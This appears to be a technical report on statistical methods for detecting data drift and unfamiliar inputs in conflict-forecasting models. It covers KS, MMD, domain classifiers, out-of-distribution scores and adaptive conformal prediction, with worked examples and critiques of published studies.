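The denominator is 0.25 at the median and about 0.01 at the value that only 1% of cases exceed, so a gap of a given size counts 25 times as much at that value as at the median. This extra sensitivity may make the test react to noise in the tail that doesn't affect the model. DataEval prints the version of the test that compares one sample with a known curve, which is a different task.

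DataEval offers three more tests of this type. Cramér–von Mises adds up the squared gaps along the whole curve and is better at finding small, diffuse changes. Mann–Whitney compares ranks, so outliers have little effect on it, but it can't detect a wider spread around the same median. Baumgartner–Weiss–Schindler also uses ranks but gives extra weight to the tails, and DataEval recommends it when the likely kind of shift is unknown.

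All five tests miss changes in how inputs relate to each other. Suppose high food prices and falling incomes used to occur in different countries and now occur in the same ones. The distribution of each input is unchanged, so every test passes, even though the combination may be far more dangerous.

### One month of data from 190 countries

Take the number of conflict deaths in each of 190 countries this month, and compare it with the past 20 years, which supply 190 × 240 = 45,600 values. The KS threshold at the 5% level is

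1.358 × √[45,790 / (190 × 45,600)] ≈ 0.099

The curves must therefore be about 0.10 apart, so roughly 19 countries have to cross the same level of violence. A new war in one country moves the curve by at most 1/190, or about 0.005, whether it kills 30 people or 30,000. A longer history would hardly help, because the threshold depends mainly on the number of new values, which is 190. Even an infinitely long history would only lower the threshold to 0.0985.

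Even together, the wars in Ethiopia and Ukraine, which accounted for much of the rise in deaths up to 2022, could move the curve by only about 0.011, a ninth of the change the test requires.

The KS test would also miss some serious data faults. In a typical month, about 25 of the 190 countries have deaths from state-based conflict. If a fault turned all 25 figures into zeros, the gap between the curves would be about 0.13 and the test would raise an alarm. If it turned only half of them into zeros, the gap would be about 0.065 and the test would not detect the fault.

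The zeros cause part of this insensitivity, because the standard KS threshold assumes that values rarely repeat and is much too strict when 87% of them are identical. DataEval has a simpler tool for categories, which compares their frequencies with a chi-squared test. If the categories were "some deaths" and "no deaths", this test would detect a change with about nine or ten extra countries instead of 19, but it would still miss a change in just one.

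Using smaller geographic units helps less than one might expect. On a grid of 13,000 squares, the KS threshold falls to about 0.012, which means a change must affect about 155 squares to be detected. Only about 130 squares have any deaths in a typical month, so that number would have to more than double before the test detected the increase. Detecting a single new war requires scoring cases individually.

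### Testing all inputs together

Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares whole cases, so it can detect a change in the relationship between inputs. It starts from a measure of similarity between two cases, called a kernel. The usual choice is

k(x, y) = exp(−‖x − y‖² / 2σ²)

which equals 1 for identical cases and approaches 0 as they move apart. Writing x for new cases and y for reference cases, the estimate is

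MMD² = [1 / n(n−1)] Σ k(x_i, x_j) + [1 / m(m−1)] Σ k(y_i, y_j) − [2 / nm] Σ k(x_i, y_j)

where the first two sums leave out each case's comparison with itself. In words, it is the average similarity within the new data, plus the average similarity within the reference, minus twice the average similarity between them. If the two sets come from the same distribution, the terms cancel apart from chance. A permutation test supplies the threshold.

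With this kernel, MMD can in principle detect any difference between two distributions. In practice, its results depend heavily on σ, which sets how far apart two cases must be to count as different. All cases look different from one another when σ is too small and alike when it is too large. The test also takes a lot of computation, because 45,790 country-months form about a billion pairs. For this reason, *Beyond Marginal Monitoring* (Pullu, Arslan and colleagues, 2026) ran its exact MMD test on samples of 3,000 rows and used an approximation based on random features for the full data.

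MMD is no better at detecting the single war. One country's data, however extreme, can change the distance by at most √2/190, about 0.007, and chance variation among 190 cases can be ten times that.

A *domain classifier* is a model trained to tell new cases from reference cases. The developer labels reference cases 0 and new cases 1, trains the model on some of them, and tests it on the rest. The score is the AUROC, the probability that the classifier rates a randomly chosen new case as more likely to be new than a randomly chosen reference case. An AUROC of 0.5 means the classifier cannot tell the two groups apart, and 1 means it separates them perfectly. DataEval uses decision trees for this and describes the method as especially good at finding subtle changes in combinations of inputs.

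A good classifier can tell new country data from training data by date alone, using columns that change steadily over time. Population grows nearly everywhere, and a count of months since the last war rises by one each month. A high score based on such columns has nothing to do with the risk of war. The classifier is also poor at spotting a new war. If the data for one country in 190 are unmistakably new and the rest look like the past, the AUROC is 0.503. For it to reach 0.6, a common alarm level, the data for 38 countries would have to be unmistakably new.

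### Many inputs, very large batches

A forecaster who tests 50 independent inputs at the 5% level has a 92% chance of at least one false alarm when nothing has changed. The Bonferroni correction divides the level by the number of tests, so the forecaster tests each input at the 0.1% level. In the 190-country example, this raises the KS threshold from about 19 countries to about 27.

Controlling the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of false alarms among the flagged inputs, is less strict than Bonferroni. The usual procedure sorts the p-values and compares the k-th smallest with k × 5% / 50, so if ten inputs have shifted, the tenth-smallest p-value only has to be 1% or lower. DataEval recommends Bonferroni when a shift in any single input calls for action, and the false discovery rate when the aim is to find out which inputs shifted.

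Prioritisation models that process reports or images have the opposite problem from country models. Their batches can be so large that trivial changes become statistically significant. With a million cases in each sample, the KS threshold is 0.002, and hardly any two days of real reports will differ by less than that.

DataEval limits this effect in a test based on reconstruction error. A neural network learns to compress and rebuild the reference images, and the test asks whether it rebuilds the new ones worse on average:

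z = (average new error − average reference error) / (σ_ref / √n_eff), with n_eff = min(n, 75)

The formula caps the image count at 75, however many arrive. At that count, the average error has to rise by about 0.19 standard deviations to raise an alarm at the 5% level. Without the cap, a batch of 10,000 images would need a rise of only 0.016. The choice of 75 is a judgement about which changes are worth an analyst's time, and a developer could reasonably choose another number.

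DataEval can also run a test such as KS on how uncertain the model is about each case. This ignores changes that don't affect the model's confidence, like a difference in lighting that leaves every truck recognisable. But it also misses changes that cause the model to make wrong predictions with high confidence.

### Neighbouring countries and consecutive months

The thresholds above assume that every value is an independent draw. Country data violate this assumption because a drought or a jump in wheat prices affects many countries in the same month, and because most conditions in a country barely change from one month to the next.

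Shared shocks make false alarms more common. If they cause data from the 190 countries to vary as much as data from 95 independent countries would, the KS test's false alarm rate rises from 5% to about 31%. Slow-moving inputs can make false alarms less common. Figures for political institutions, for example, barely change from month to month, so comparing them with recent months will almost never raise an alarm by chance. But once a trend crosses the threshold, the alarm is likely to repeat month after month, and the repeats are not new evidence.

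A permutation test doesn't solve this, because shuffling assumes that the cases are interchangeable. Pullu and colleagues note that repeated tests against one shared reference are dependent on each other, which makes a 5% level harder to interpret. They instead set one threshold using the test's distances in 29 periods before they introduced any change.

A conflict forecaster could do the same by measuring how far each past month lies from the months before it, and raising an alarm only when the current month's distance exceeds 95% of those past distances. This keeps each month's countries together, so shared shocks count as part of normal variation. It is probably the best option, but 240 months with overlapping comparison periods contain much less information than 240 independent ones. In the retail data, a single odd period, about 20 times the average, largely determined the threshold.

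### Recent comparisons

None of the published comparisons described here used conflict data. The closest in size is Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf*, which ran five detectors on American census records with 14 inputs. In one setting nothing changed for 30 days. In another, everyone's recorded age rose gradually by 5 to 20 years. These are the averages over five runs with batches of 200, close to the number of countries in the world:

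| Detector | False alarm days out of 30 | Drift days caught, 5-year shift | Drift days caught, 20-year shift | Days to first alarm, 20-year shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KS | 0.2 | 30% | 90% | 2.0 |
| Population stability index | 1.6 | 40% | 84% | 2.6 |
| Least-squares density difference | 0.2 | 8% | 74% | 3.6 |
| Domain classifier | 0.4 | 0% | 46% | 6.4 |
| MMD | 0.0 | 0% | 0% | no alarm |

The population stability index, a standard measure in credit scoring, sorts values into ten bins and adds up (new share − old share) × ln(new share / old share) for each bin. An index above 0.2 raises an alarm. With batches of 50, the index raised an alarm on all 30 quiet days. Chance alone explains these alarms, since the expected index with no change is about 9/n, or 0.18 for a batch of 50 and 0.045 for a batch of 200. Least-squares density difference directly estimates the distance between two distributions.

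MMD failed even though it can in theory detect any change in the data's distribution. Singh attributes the failure to the default kernel settings. One of the 14 inputs is capital gains in dollars, and without rescaling, differences of thousands of dollars outweigh a 20-year difference in age. The same problem can arise with country data that include both population and infant mortality. In *Cloud-Native Evaluation-as-a-Service* (2026), MMD and KS both detected the change in all 50 synthetic trials, but all ten inputs shifted at once in those trials.

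Singh also concludes that the Bonferroni correction substantially reduced false alarms, but the study's counts with and without it are identical for every test at every batch size. The KS counts probably match because the software had already applied the correction. Seldon's *alibi_detect.cd.ks*, the manual for the KS detector in a library that Singh used, lists Bonferroni as the default. Without the correction, fourteen tests at the 5% level should have raised false alarms on about half of the days.

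Pullu and colleagues tested larger and more varied data. On images with added noise, detection depended most on the share of the batch that had changed. KS needed 50 images when all of them were noisy, 200 when half were, and 10,000 when a tenth were. Batch tests may also miss changes made by a careful opponent. When the images contained small alterations designed to fool a classifier, KS caught none of the changes in the harder of two image sets and MMD caught 7%, with 1,000 images in each test.

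They also used artificial data in which the inputs stay the same while their relationship to the outcome changes. MMD detected the change in all five families of data, but KS never detected it in two of them. However, the researchers ran the tests on the outcomes as well as the inputs, which a conflict forecaster can do only after the outcomes are known.

The largest trial used 137.5 million rows from Trendyol's recommendation system, with an artificial outcome that the researchers could alter. For strong changes, the approximate version of MMD caught 80.4% of affected periods with a false alarm rate of 3.2%. That rate is somewhat too low because some of the unchanged periods used to measure it had also been used to set the threshold. KS raised an alarm in every period, changed or not, because columns resembling identification numbers always differed from the reference. No test reliably detected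 weak changes, which altered about 1.4% of outcomes in an affected period. In a model covering 190 countries, a change in one country would affect an even smaller share of the data, about 0.5%.

### The input check in the VIEWS pipeline

VIEWS reserved a place for drift detection in its data loader, the software that fetches the model's inputs. Version 1.0.0 of the pipeline kept the drift thresholds in a file named drift_detection.py. Version 2.2.0 places a "Drift Check" right after the download but before a step that can replace Uppsala and ACLED figures with newer ones, so the newer figures would not be checked.

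The loader gets its data through a program called viewser, which contains the tests. viewser's *Drift Detection* describes their main purpose as catching faulty data, for example after a source changes its interface without notice. Most are therefore simple checks for too many missing values or zeros in the whole dataset, one month, one place or one input. Others compare the latest data with a preceding period, including a KS test on each input and a count of outliers across all inputs. VIEWS lists the same tests in the released version 6.5.2.

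The example settings compare the latest month with roughly the previous 30 and raise a KS alarm when the p-value is below 2% (1/p above 50). With 190 countries, this requires a gap of about 0.11 between the two cumulative distributions, equivalent to about 21 countries. Because the reference period moves forward each month, the test could miss a change spread over several years. The documentation mentions no correction for the number of inputs. If the test's assumptions held, a model with 400 inputs, about as many as the random forest in the 2020 competition, would average eight false KS alarms a month.

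The simpler checks may be more useful. In the sample output, from May 2024, the share of zeros in state-based deaths triggers an alarm while the KS test passes. If the alarm's threshold of 0.01 means a relative change of 1%, two countries moving from no deaths to some would be enough to trigger it, which must happen in many ordinary months.

One check could in principle react to a single new war. It raises an alarm when an input's most extreme value in a month is more than a set number of standard deviations (three in the example settings) from that month's average across countries. But it ignores each country's past, so a long war like Ukraine's would set it off every month. Even if an input were normally distributed, the most extreme of 190 values would be more than three standard deviations from the average about 40% of the time.

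VIEWS has a separate monitor, *ForecastDrift*, that checks the forecasts instead of the inputs by comparing each run with up to 12 earlier ones. It can show that the forecasts have changed, but not whether the cause is a fault, a new model or a new war.

The pipeline's documentation does not list the input tests run in monthly production, their thresholds or the alarms they have raised. PRIO (2026) states that the production code is public, so outsiders can look for the tests and thresholds there. To judge whether the tests work, they would also need a log of the alarms and what the VIEWS team found when it investigated them.

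## Scoring a single case for unfamiliarity

A new war in one country barely changes the result of a batch test, but an out-of-distribution (OOD) detector scores each case separately, so it can flag a single unfamiliar country-month, satellite image or field report. The developer sets a threshold, often the level that 95% of familiar cases stay below, and the detector flags any case that scores higher. Each score in common use measures something that tends to accompany novelty, rather than novelty itself, so it fails when a case has one without the other. The evidence comes mainly from photographs, with some from documents, surveillance video and materials science. None of the studies described here used conflict or intelligence data.

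### Model confidence and entropy

The simplest score needs only the model's output. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, took the probability that a classifier gives to its top answer and treated a low value as a sign of unfamiliar input. A close relative is the entropy of all the probabilities,

H(p) = −Σ p_i ln p_i

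which is zero when the model is certain and highest when every answer is equally likely.

Both scores flag close calls as unfamiliar cases. Suppose a model forecasts the chance of at least 25 battle deaths in a country-month. A country where fighting has hovered around 25 deaths a month for years gets a forecast near 50% and an entropy of 0.69, the maximum for two outcomes. A long-peaceful country whose conditions match nothing in the training data may get a forecast of 1% and an entropy of 0.06. The detector flags the first country, even though the training data contains many cases like it, and misses the second. Any model of rare events is prone to this error, because by default it forecasts a very low chance of the event.

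Models that sort reports by topic have the same weakness. A routine report on both smuggling and piracy looks novel because the model splits the probability between the two topics. If a report describes a new kind of attack in the vocabulary of an old kind, the model confidently gives it one label and doesn't flag it as unfamiliar. A target-recognition model in a US Air Force test was confidently wrong in much the same way.

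### Distance to the training cases

Distance scores first turn a case into a list of numbers. A country-month already is one. For a report or an image, the numbers usually come from an inner layer of a neural network, and researchers call them *features* or an *embedding*. The nearest-neighbour score is the average distance from the new case to the k most similar training cases, with k often 5 or 10. The Mahalanobis score measures the distance to the centre of the nearest class of training cases, in units of the normal spread:

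s(x) = min over c of (e(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (e(x) − μ_c)

Here e(x) is the list of features, μ_c is the average for class c, and Σ records how much the features vary and how they vary together. Because of Σ, a country can score high for an unusual combination of inputs even if each input is ordinary.

These scores respond to any difference, important or not. *When to Trust a PFN* (2026), which tests detectors on tabular data like that used for countries, notes that the nearest-neighbour score reacts to input changes that may not affect the outcome. For example, a new census that revises a country's population by a third would make the country look unfamiliar without changing its risk of war.

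Extra inputs also make real novelty harder to detect. Suppose a model has 50 independent, normally distributed inputs, and a detector flags cases whose squared Mahalanobis distance from the average exceeds 67.5, as it does in 5% of ordinary cases. A value four standard deviations from the average on a given input occurs by chance about 6 times in 100,000. A country with one such value and 49 ordinary ones has an expected squared distance of 16 + 49 = 65, and the detector would miss most such countries. If it used only the unusual input, the threshold for the same 5% rate would be 3.84, and it would flag all of them.

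In monthly country data, the nearest neighbours of a given country-month are usually the same country's adjacent months. Most months in the training data have close neighbours both before and after them, but a new month has only earlier ones. If the training data ended four years ago, it has none within 48 months. A threshold based on distances within the training data will then be too low, and the detector will flag ordinary countries only because time has passed. Developers can largely avoid this by basing the threshold on distances from whole years that they leave out of the reference set.

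### Reconstruction error

Reconstruction error can test a batch or score a single case. A network called an autoencoder reduces the case to a few numbers and rebuilds it from them, and the score is the average squared difference between the original and the rebuilt version. If food prices and incomes have always moved in opposite directions, the network can store both as one number, and it then makes errors when rebuilding a month in which both rise. For an image, the errors also form a map of where the oddity lies, which DataEval recommends for local defects such as sensor damage.

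Reconstruction error is high for anything that is hard to compress, whether or not it is new. A war as large as Ukraine's has few precedents in the training data, so a model may keep reconstructing its country-months poorly long after analysts have stopped finding them surprising. A low error for something new is more troubling, and it can occur because a network that has learned to reconstruct edges, colours and surfaces can also reconstruct a new object made of them. Researchers found that a large image generator trained on everyday photographs often reconstructed pictures of textures accurately, although it had never trained on them.

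### How researchers grade these scores

Most studies grade a detector by its AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots the share of novel cases that the detector catches against its false alarm rate, for every possible threshold. As *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) explains, this area is the same ranking probability that grades a domain classifier, with a tie counted as half:

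AUROC = P(novel case scores higher than familiar case) + ½ P(tie)

One can estimate it by pairing every novel test case with every familiar one and counting the pairs the score puts in the right order.

A detector's AUROC depends heavily on how researchers build the test. Balachandran (2026), in *Decodable but Not Detectable*, audited a detector on a collection of scanned documents and got an AUROC of 0.326, far below the 0.5 expected from guessing. The test treated memos as novel even though the training data included them, so the detector correctly scored them as familiar. After Balachandran removed the memos from the training data and refitted the model, the same detector scored 0.911. An agency would get a similarly misleading result if it tested a detector by labelling a topic "new" when the training data already covered it.

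### The argument that these scores measure the wrong thing

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue that confidence and distance scores fail for the same reason, and that adjusting the scores cannot fix the problem. A classifier can learn to tell cars from trucks without learning what distinguishes a dog from both. Its confidence reflects how clearly a case belongs to one known class rather than another, and its features capture what separates those classes. Neither measures the probability that a case came from outside the training distribution.

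In one small experiment, a network trained to distinguish airplanes, cats and trucks reached 95% accuracy and was then shown pictures of dogs. Its training had not required it to tell dogs from cats, so its features for the two were nearly the same, and the Mahalanobis score had an AUROC of only 0.537. In another small experiment, a network trained on cars and trucks labelled dogs as trucks as confidently as it labelled real trucks.

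Li and colleagues then tested 14 image models, treating the 1,000 categories of the ImageNet photograph collection as familiar and pictures of other objects, textures, and wild species as unfamiliar. At a false alarm rate of 5%, the confidence score missed 66.5% of the unfamiliar pictures on average, and entropy and two related scores missed over 60%. The largest model, pretrained on internet-scale data, missed 56% of the objects from other categories. The confidence score was also poor at separating familiar photographs that contain several objects from unfamiliar ones. Its AUROC was only about 0.6 on this task, because the models divided their confidence among the objects.

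The experiment closest to security reports used text. A language model had learned to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither, and was right 96.3% of the time. When the test sentences came from image captions instead, the scores missed 95% to 96% of them at a 5% false alarm rate, no better than flagging 5% of cases at random. For sentences adapted from questions about Wikipedia, the results table shows 83% to 88% missed, though the paper's text gives a figure above 92%. The caption result is less serious than it looks because captions call for the same three answers as the training data, and an alarm would serve little purpose if the model still answers correctly.

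To find where the errors of distance scores come from, Li and colleagues trained a linear classifier on the features of familiar and unfamiliar pictures together, an advantage no real detector has. They treat this classifier's error as the minimum for any distance score, although a more flexible classifier might lower it somewhat. Even for the largest model, the minimum was more than 5 points of AUROC in the hardest test. Much of the error above this minimum came from irrelevant features. Choosing the combinations of features that best separated the two sets raised the Mahalanobis score's AUROC by over 10 points on average, but the best combinations for one kind of unfamiliar picture made detection of other kinds worse. To choose well, a developer would have to know in advance what the novelty will be.

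*MOOD* (2026) reports a similar split in predicting materials' properties, a numerical task like conflict forecasting. In three of its five tasks, even a linear classifier trained on cases labeled as familiar or novel scored at chance (0.49 to 0.50), so it found no sign of novelty in the features. In the other two, this kind of classifier reached 0.60, about 0.08 above the average detector.

The usual remedies helped only in part. *Outlier exposure*, which trains the model to be unsure about a collection of odd pictures, improved detection of most new categories but cut accuracy by over 10% on altered versions of familiar ones. Adding an "anything else" category worked only for new categories that resembled its examples. With cups and skyscrapers as examples, a model that knew keyboards and porcupines recognised bottles and cans as new, but not hamsters or mice. Bayesian methods, which measure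 uncertainty about the model itself, became less useful as the training data grew, because additional familiar data reduce that uncertainty without adding information about unfamiliar cases.

Modelling the familiar data directly does not solve the problem either. By Bayes' rule, the probability that x is novel depends on the ratio p(x | novel) / p(x), and a model of familiar data supplies only the denominator. Suppose familiar and novel values follow bell curves of the same width, centred on 0 and 2 respectively. A perfect model of the familiar data gives −3 and +3 the same novelty score, and its AUROC is 0.86. Scoring higher values as more likely to be novel raises the AUROC to 0.92.

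### When detection is possible

In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) study which kinds of novelty a detector can learn to catch from familiar data alone. They call detection learnable if, as the training data grow, some method's error approaches the best achievable at a guaranteed rate for every permitted pairing of familiar and novel data. Detection is not learnable if every pairing is permitted, because the same training data are compatible with many kinds of novelty that call for different rules. They prove that it is learnable in some narrower settings, including images that differ clearly in content and style from the familiar ones, and conclude that nobody should expect one detector to work everywhere.

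Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, relax the definition to also count detection as learnable if a method succeeds with enough data, even if nobody can say beforehand how much is enough. In their results below, "limited range" means that the familiar cases all lie within a known distance of one another.

| What the developer can assume | Learnable with enough data? | Amount of data known beforehand? |
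|---|---|---|
| Familiar and novel cases never overlap | No | No |
| A gap of known size separates them | Yes | Yes, if familiar cases have a limited range |
| No overlap, and the frequency of familiar (or of novel) cases changes smoothly | Yes | Yes, if familiar cases have a limited range |
| No overlap, and familiar cases fill a convex region (one without dents or holes) | No, with two or more inputs | No |
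| The same, and no single point or boundary holds a large share of familiar cases | Yes | No |

If novel cases always lie more than a distance τ from familiar ones, the detector can simply flag any case farther than τ from every training case. It will never miss a novel case, and its false alarms become rarer as more training data fill the familiar region. A nearest-neighbour score works in much the same way, so the gap result gives it some theoretical support when a gap exists.

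Without a gap between familiar and novel cases, the guarantee is almost worthless for rare events. Garov and Chaudhuri prove that if the two kinds of case never overlap but can lie arbitrarily close together, no method can guarantee an error rate below α(1 − α), where α is the share of cases that are novel. If 1 report in 1,000 is novel, this limit is 0.0999%, barely below the 0.1% error rate of a detector that never flags anything.

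Officials most want a warning when a peaceful country is about to go to war. In data on past violence, however, such a country looks the same as one that will stay at peace, so the two kinds of case overlap completely. Broken data feeds and reports in a language absent from the training data probably differ enough from the familiar cases to be detected.

### What defenders of these methods can reply

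A detector can work without a theoretical guarantee. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that existing methods may succeed because real data have helpful properties that the theory's worst cases lack. Balachandran's corrected tests support this for documents. When the new class was memos, résumés, forms or scientific papers, the plain Mahalanobis score had an AUROC of 0.86 to 0.94. When it was a newsgroup on Macintosh hardware, no detector without access to novel examples got above 0.60, while a classifier trained on such examples reached 0.88.

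Better features can also repair some of the failures. According to *Domain Feature Collapse* (2025), a network trained only on X-rays tends to discard the information that a picture is an X-ray, because it doesn't help diagnose disease. The network then can't recognise when a picture shows something else. Screening cases first with features from a broadly pretrained network restored detection. *A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection* (2025) finds that *relative Mahalanobis*, which subtracts each case's distance to the training data as a whole, beats the ordinary version in most settings. Li and colleagues found little or no gain from it in vision transformers, one family of networks. The two results are compatible, because those transformers had been trained on ImageNet's own categories, whereas the gains were largest for models that had not been fine-tuned on those categories.

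A more accurate model does not always provide better features for detecting unfamiliar cases. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) compared 56 versions of one image network across 21 detection methods and found that as accuracy rose, detection first improved and then declined. A team that upgrades its forecasting model should therefore retest the detector.

Zhang and Wischik, in *Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection*, defend the ratio p(x | novel) / p(x | familiar) as a principled score. Their defense concedes Li and colleagues' main point, because estimating the ratio requires some idea of what novel cases look like. DataEval's domain classifier learns this from the incoming data. When used for OOD detection, it scores each case by how consistently it classifies that case as new. This can work when many similar novel cases arrive together, but not for a single new war.

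Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, argue instead that a monitor should catch wrong predictions, whether or not the case is new. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026), which concerns aircraft that use cameras to land, likewise treats out-of-distribution detection as at best a rough proxy for error. By this standard, low confidence on an ambiguous but familiar report is a legitimate warning. The standard is harder to apply to conflict forecasts, because the outcomes needed to check whether a monitor catches errors may not be known for years.

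Li and colleagues are right that confidence and distance scores offer no general guarantee of catching novelty. Whether a score is worth using depends on the kind of novelty expected. A developer can test this by withholding real examples of that kind, such as a past war, a new weapon or a province with no earlier coverage, and checking whether the detector flags them.

### Sorting 100,000 reports a day

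Even a good score can produce mostly false alarms when novel cases are rare. Suppose an agency receives 100,000 reports a day, of which 100 are truly novel, and its detector catches 90% of the novel ones with a false alarm rate of 5%. It would flag 90 novel reports and 4,995 ordinary ones, so only 1.8% of its flags would be correct. At two minutes per flag, checking them all would take about 170 hours, or a full working day for 21 analysts.

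For half the flags to be right, the detector could raise no more than 90 false alarms a day, which is a false alarm rate of 90 / 99,900, or about 0.09%. That is about 55 times lower. Such a low rate is also hard to measure, because a test on 10,000 ordinary reports would produce only about nine false alarms.

AUROC barely reflects this problem, because it measures how often a novel case scores higher than a familiar one, regardless of how rare novel cases are. If the scores of both groups follow bell curves of equal width, the agency's detector has an AUROC of 0.98, which most researchers would call excellent. Catching 90% of novel cases with a false alarm rate of 0.09% would take an AUROC of about 0.999. On the same assumption, Balachandran's best result on the memos, 0.937, would mean a false alarm rate of about 19% at the same catch rate, which would flag nearly 19,000 ordinary reports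 every day.

Raising the threshold makes a larger share of flags correct, but the detector misses more novel reports. With the 0.98 detector, half the flags are correct once the threshold is high enough to produce about 62 flags a day, but it then catches only 31 of the 100 novel reports. Ma, Zou and Liu, in *A Online Statistical Framework for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, propose a rule that adjusts the threshold as cases arrive and keeps the expected share of wrong flags below a chosen level. This limits the time analysts spend on wrong flags, but the rule cannot find novel reports that receive low unfamiliarity scores.

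The same detector is more useful for ranking reports than for raising alarms. If analysts read the 200 highest-scoring reports each day, they would find about 48 of the 100 novel ones. If they read 200 random reports each day, they would find about one novel report every five days. These figures depend on the highest scores that ordinary reports receive, where real data often depart from a bell curve, so an agency would have to check the figures on its own reports.

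*Benchmark AUC Is Not Deployable Reliability* (2026) tested detectors of unusual events in surveillance video at ten frames a second, or 36,000 frames an hour. When training and test footage came from the same collection, detectors set to catch 90% of the anomalous frames raised a median of 26,406 false alarms an hour, equal to about 73% of all frames. On footage from other collections, the median was 32,456, or 90% of frames, the same rate as flagging frames at random. According to the paper, a detector with an AUROC between 0.7 and 0.9 can produce this many false alarms in practice.

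*What Information Matters?* (2026) recommends using the area under the precision–recall curve instead when novel cases are rare. Precision is the share of flags that are right, and recall is the share of novel cases caught. Random flagging scores about the base rate, which is 0.001 for the agency above, so a detector gets no credit for correctly passing thousands of routine reports. But the test data must contain novel cases at a realistic rate, because random flagging would score 0.5 on a test set that is half novel.

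After a correct flag, the analyst still has to work out what is new, because a corrupted file and the first report of a new weapon can get the same score. In *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Jaziri, Rogmann and colleagues (2026) found that several detectors separated familiar pictures from unfamiliar ones well, but gave similar scores to flipped pictures, deliberately altered ones and entirely new subjects. They also proved that, under mild conditions, different kinds of shift can produce exactly the same distribution of any single score. Their method records several measurements while an image generator removes noise from the case in stages, and it can often distinguish these kinds of shift in images and tables.

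## Forecasts that state their own uncertainty

An out-of-distribution detector checks a model's inputs separately from its forecast. The forecast itself can also show uncertainty if the model gives a *prediction set*, a range or list of outcomes that should contain the truth with a stated probability, such as 90%. If the sets widened whenever conditions were new, officials would see the change in the forecast. That depends on how the forecaster builds the sets, and the simplest version of the best-known method makes them the same width for every case.

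### Conformal prediction step by step

Conformal prediction uses a model's past errors to turn its single-number forecasts into prediction sets. It works with any model. Randahl, Hjort and Williams (2026), in *pintervals*, a guide to software for social scientists, describe a full version, which refits the model for every candidate outcome, and a cheaper "split" version, which fits it once. The split version has four steps:

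1. Set aside some past cases with known outcomes, called the calibration set, and train the model on the rest.
2. Forecast each calibration case and record the size of the error, |y − f(x)|, where f(x) is the forecast and y is the outcome.
3. Sort the n errors from smallest to largest and take the one in position (n + 1)(1 − a), rounded up. Call it q. Here a is the accepted miss rate, which is 0.10 for a 90% set.
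4. For a new case, include every outcome from f(x) − q to f(x) + q.

With 99 calibration cases, q is the 90th smallest error. If q is 25 deaths and the model forecasts 40, the set runs from 15 to 65.

The 90% guarantee comes from ranking the new case's error among the 99 old ones. If the new case is just like the old ones, its error is equally likely to take any of the 100 ranks, so it has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90 and therefore no larger than q. The guarantee holds even for a poor model, though its sets will be wide. But the cases must be *exchangeable*, meaning that shuffling the old and new cases together would not change their joint probability.

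A distribution shift breaks this condition. Suppose the errors follow a bell curve and a new phase of a war doubles their spread. The set keeps its old width, so it now contains the truth only 59% of the time, although the published forecast is still labeled 90%.

Dividing each error by the model's own estimate of its likely error makes the width of the prediction set vary from case to case. However, an unfamiliar case then gets a wide set only if the model already expects to do badly there. Another variant, which gives more weight to the calibration cases that most resemble the new one, can restore the guarantee under covariate shift. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, point out that this has two requirements. The forecaster must know, or estimate very accurately, how much more or less common each combination of inputs has become. The link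 between inputs and outcomes must also be unchanged, which is not the case under concept drift.

### Widening the sets after a miss

Gibbs and Candès propose a rule that adjusts the sets as outcomes arrive:

a(t+1) = a(t) + g(a − err(t))

Here a is the target miss rate, a(t) is the working level used to build the set in period t, and g is the step size. The term err(t) equals 1 after a miss and 0 after a hit. A lower working level gives a wider set. With a = 0.10 and g = 0.02, a miss lowers the level from 0.10 to 0.082, and a hit raises it from 0.10 to 0.102. Nine hits undo one miss, so the level holds steady only if about one forecast in ten misses.

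Six misses in a row would lower the level from 0.10 to −0.008. When the level is below zero, the set contains every possible outcome and can't miss, so the level rises by 0.002 a period and returns to zero after four periods.

Steadily widening sets can therefore serve as a warning. In stable conditions the level's rises and falls roughly cancel out, but if it keeps falling, recent errors are larger than those in the calibration set. The signal also responds to concept drift, which tests on the inputs cannot reveal. However, the warning comes late because the sets widen only after misses, so in a new war they grow only after the first deaths are in the data. Formal alarms built from repeated misses are late for the same reason.

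The rule has a guarantee that holds however the data change. Over T periods, the share of misses differs from a by at most

[max(a(1), 1 − a(1)) + g] / (gT)

With the settings above, the bound is 46/T. For daily share prices, it falls to five percentage points after 920 trading days, or less than four years. For one country's monthly conflict forecasts, reaching the same bound would take 77 years. Even then, the guarantee applies only to the average, so a model could cover every quiet month and have all its misses during a war.

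The published tests of the rule used financial and election data. In forecasts of share-price volatility, sets with a fixed level covered the volatility of Fannie Mae, the American mortgage company, too rarely during the 2008 crisis, while the adaptive sets' coverage stayed within chance variation of 90%. Gibbs and Candès plotted four shares on which the fixed method clearly failed, but they report that the adaptive rule did well on all 12 they examined. They also replayed county vote counts from the 2020 US presidential election in order of time zone. The fixed method's coverage fell at the zone changes, but the adaptive method's coverage held steady.

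In both tests, each outcome was known before the next forecast. Gibbs and Candès list late outcomes as an open problem. This problem is serious for VIEWS, whose longest forecasts would supply no err(t) for three years. The step size is also hard to choose, because a small one makes the method adapt slowly and a large one makes the sets swing between too narrow and too wide. A later version, in *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022), adapts to the size of the shift without the forecaster having to know it beforehand.

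When a forecasting method adapts better to change, its uncertainty estimates can give a weaker warning that conditions have changed. *Online Conformal Inference with Retrospective Adjustment for Faster Adaptation to Distribution Shift* (Jun and Ohn, 2025) tests several adaptive methods on electricity prices, American crime rates and the share price of the insurer AIG around the 2008 crisis. When the data changed, the standard methods lost coverage sharply and their prediction sets widened considerably, and both recovered gradually. Jun and Ohn's method, which recalculates all recent errors with the latest model at every step, kept coverage nearly constant with almost no widening. In a simulation with one abrupt change, its sets were 30% narrower than those of the same model without recalculation.

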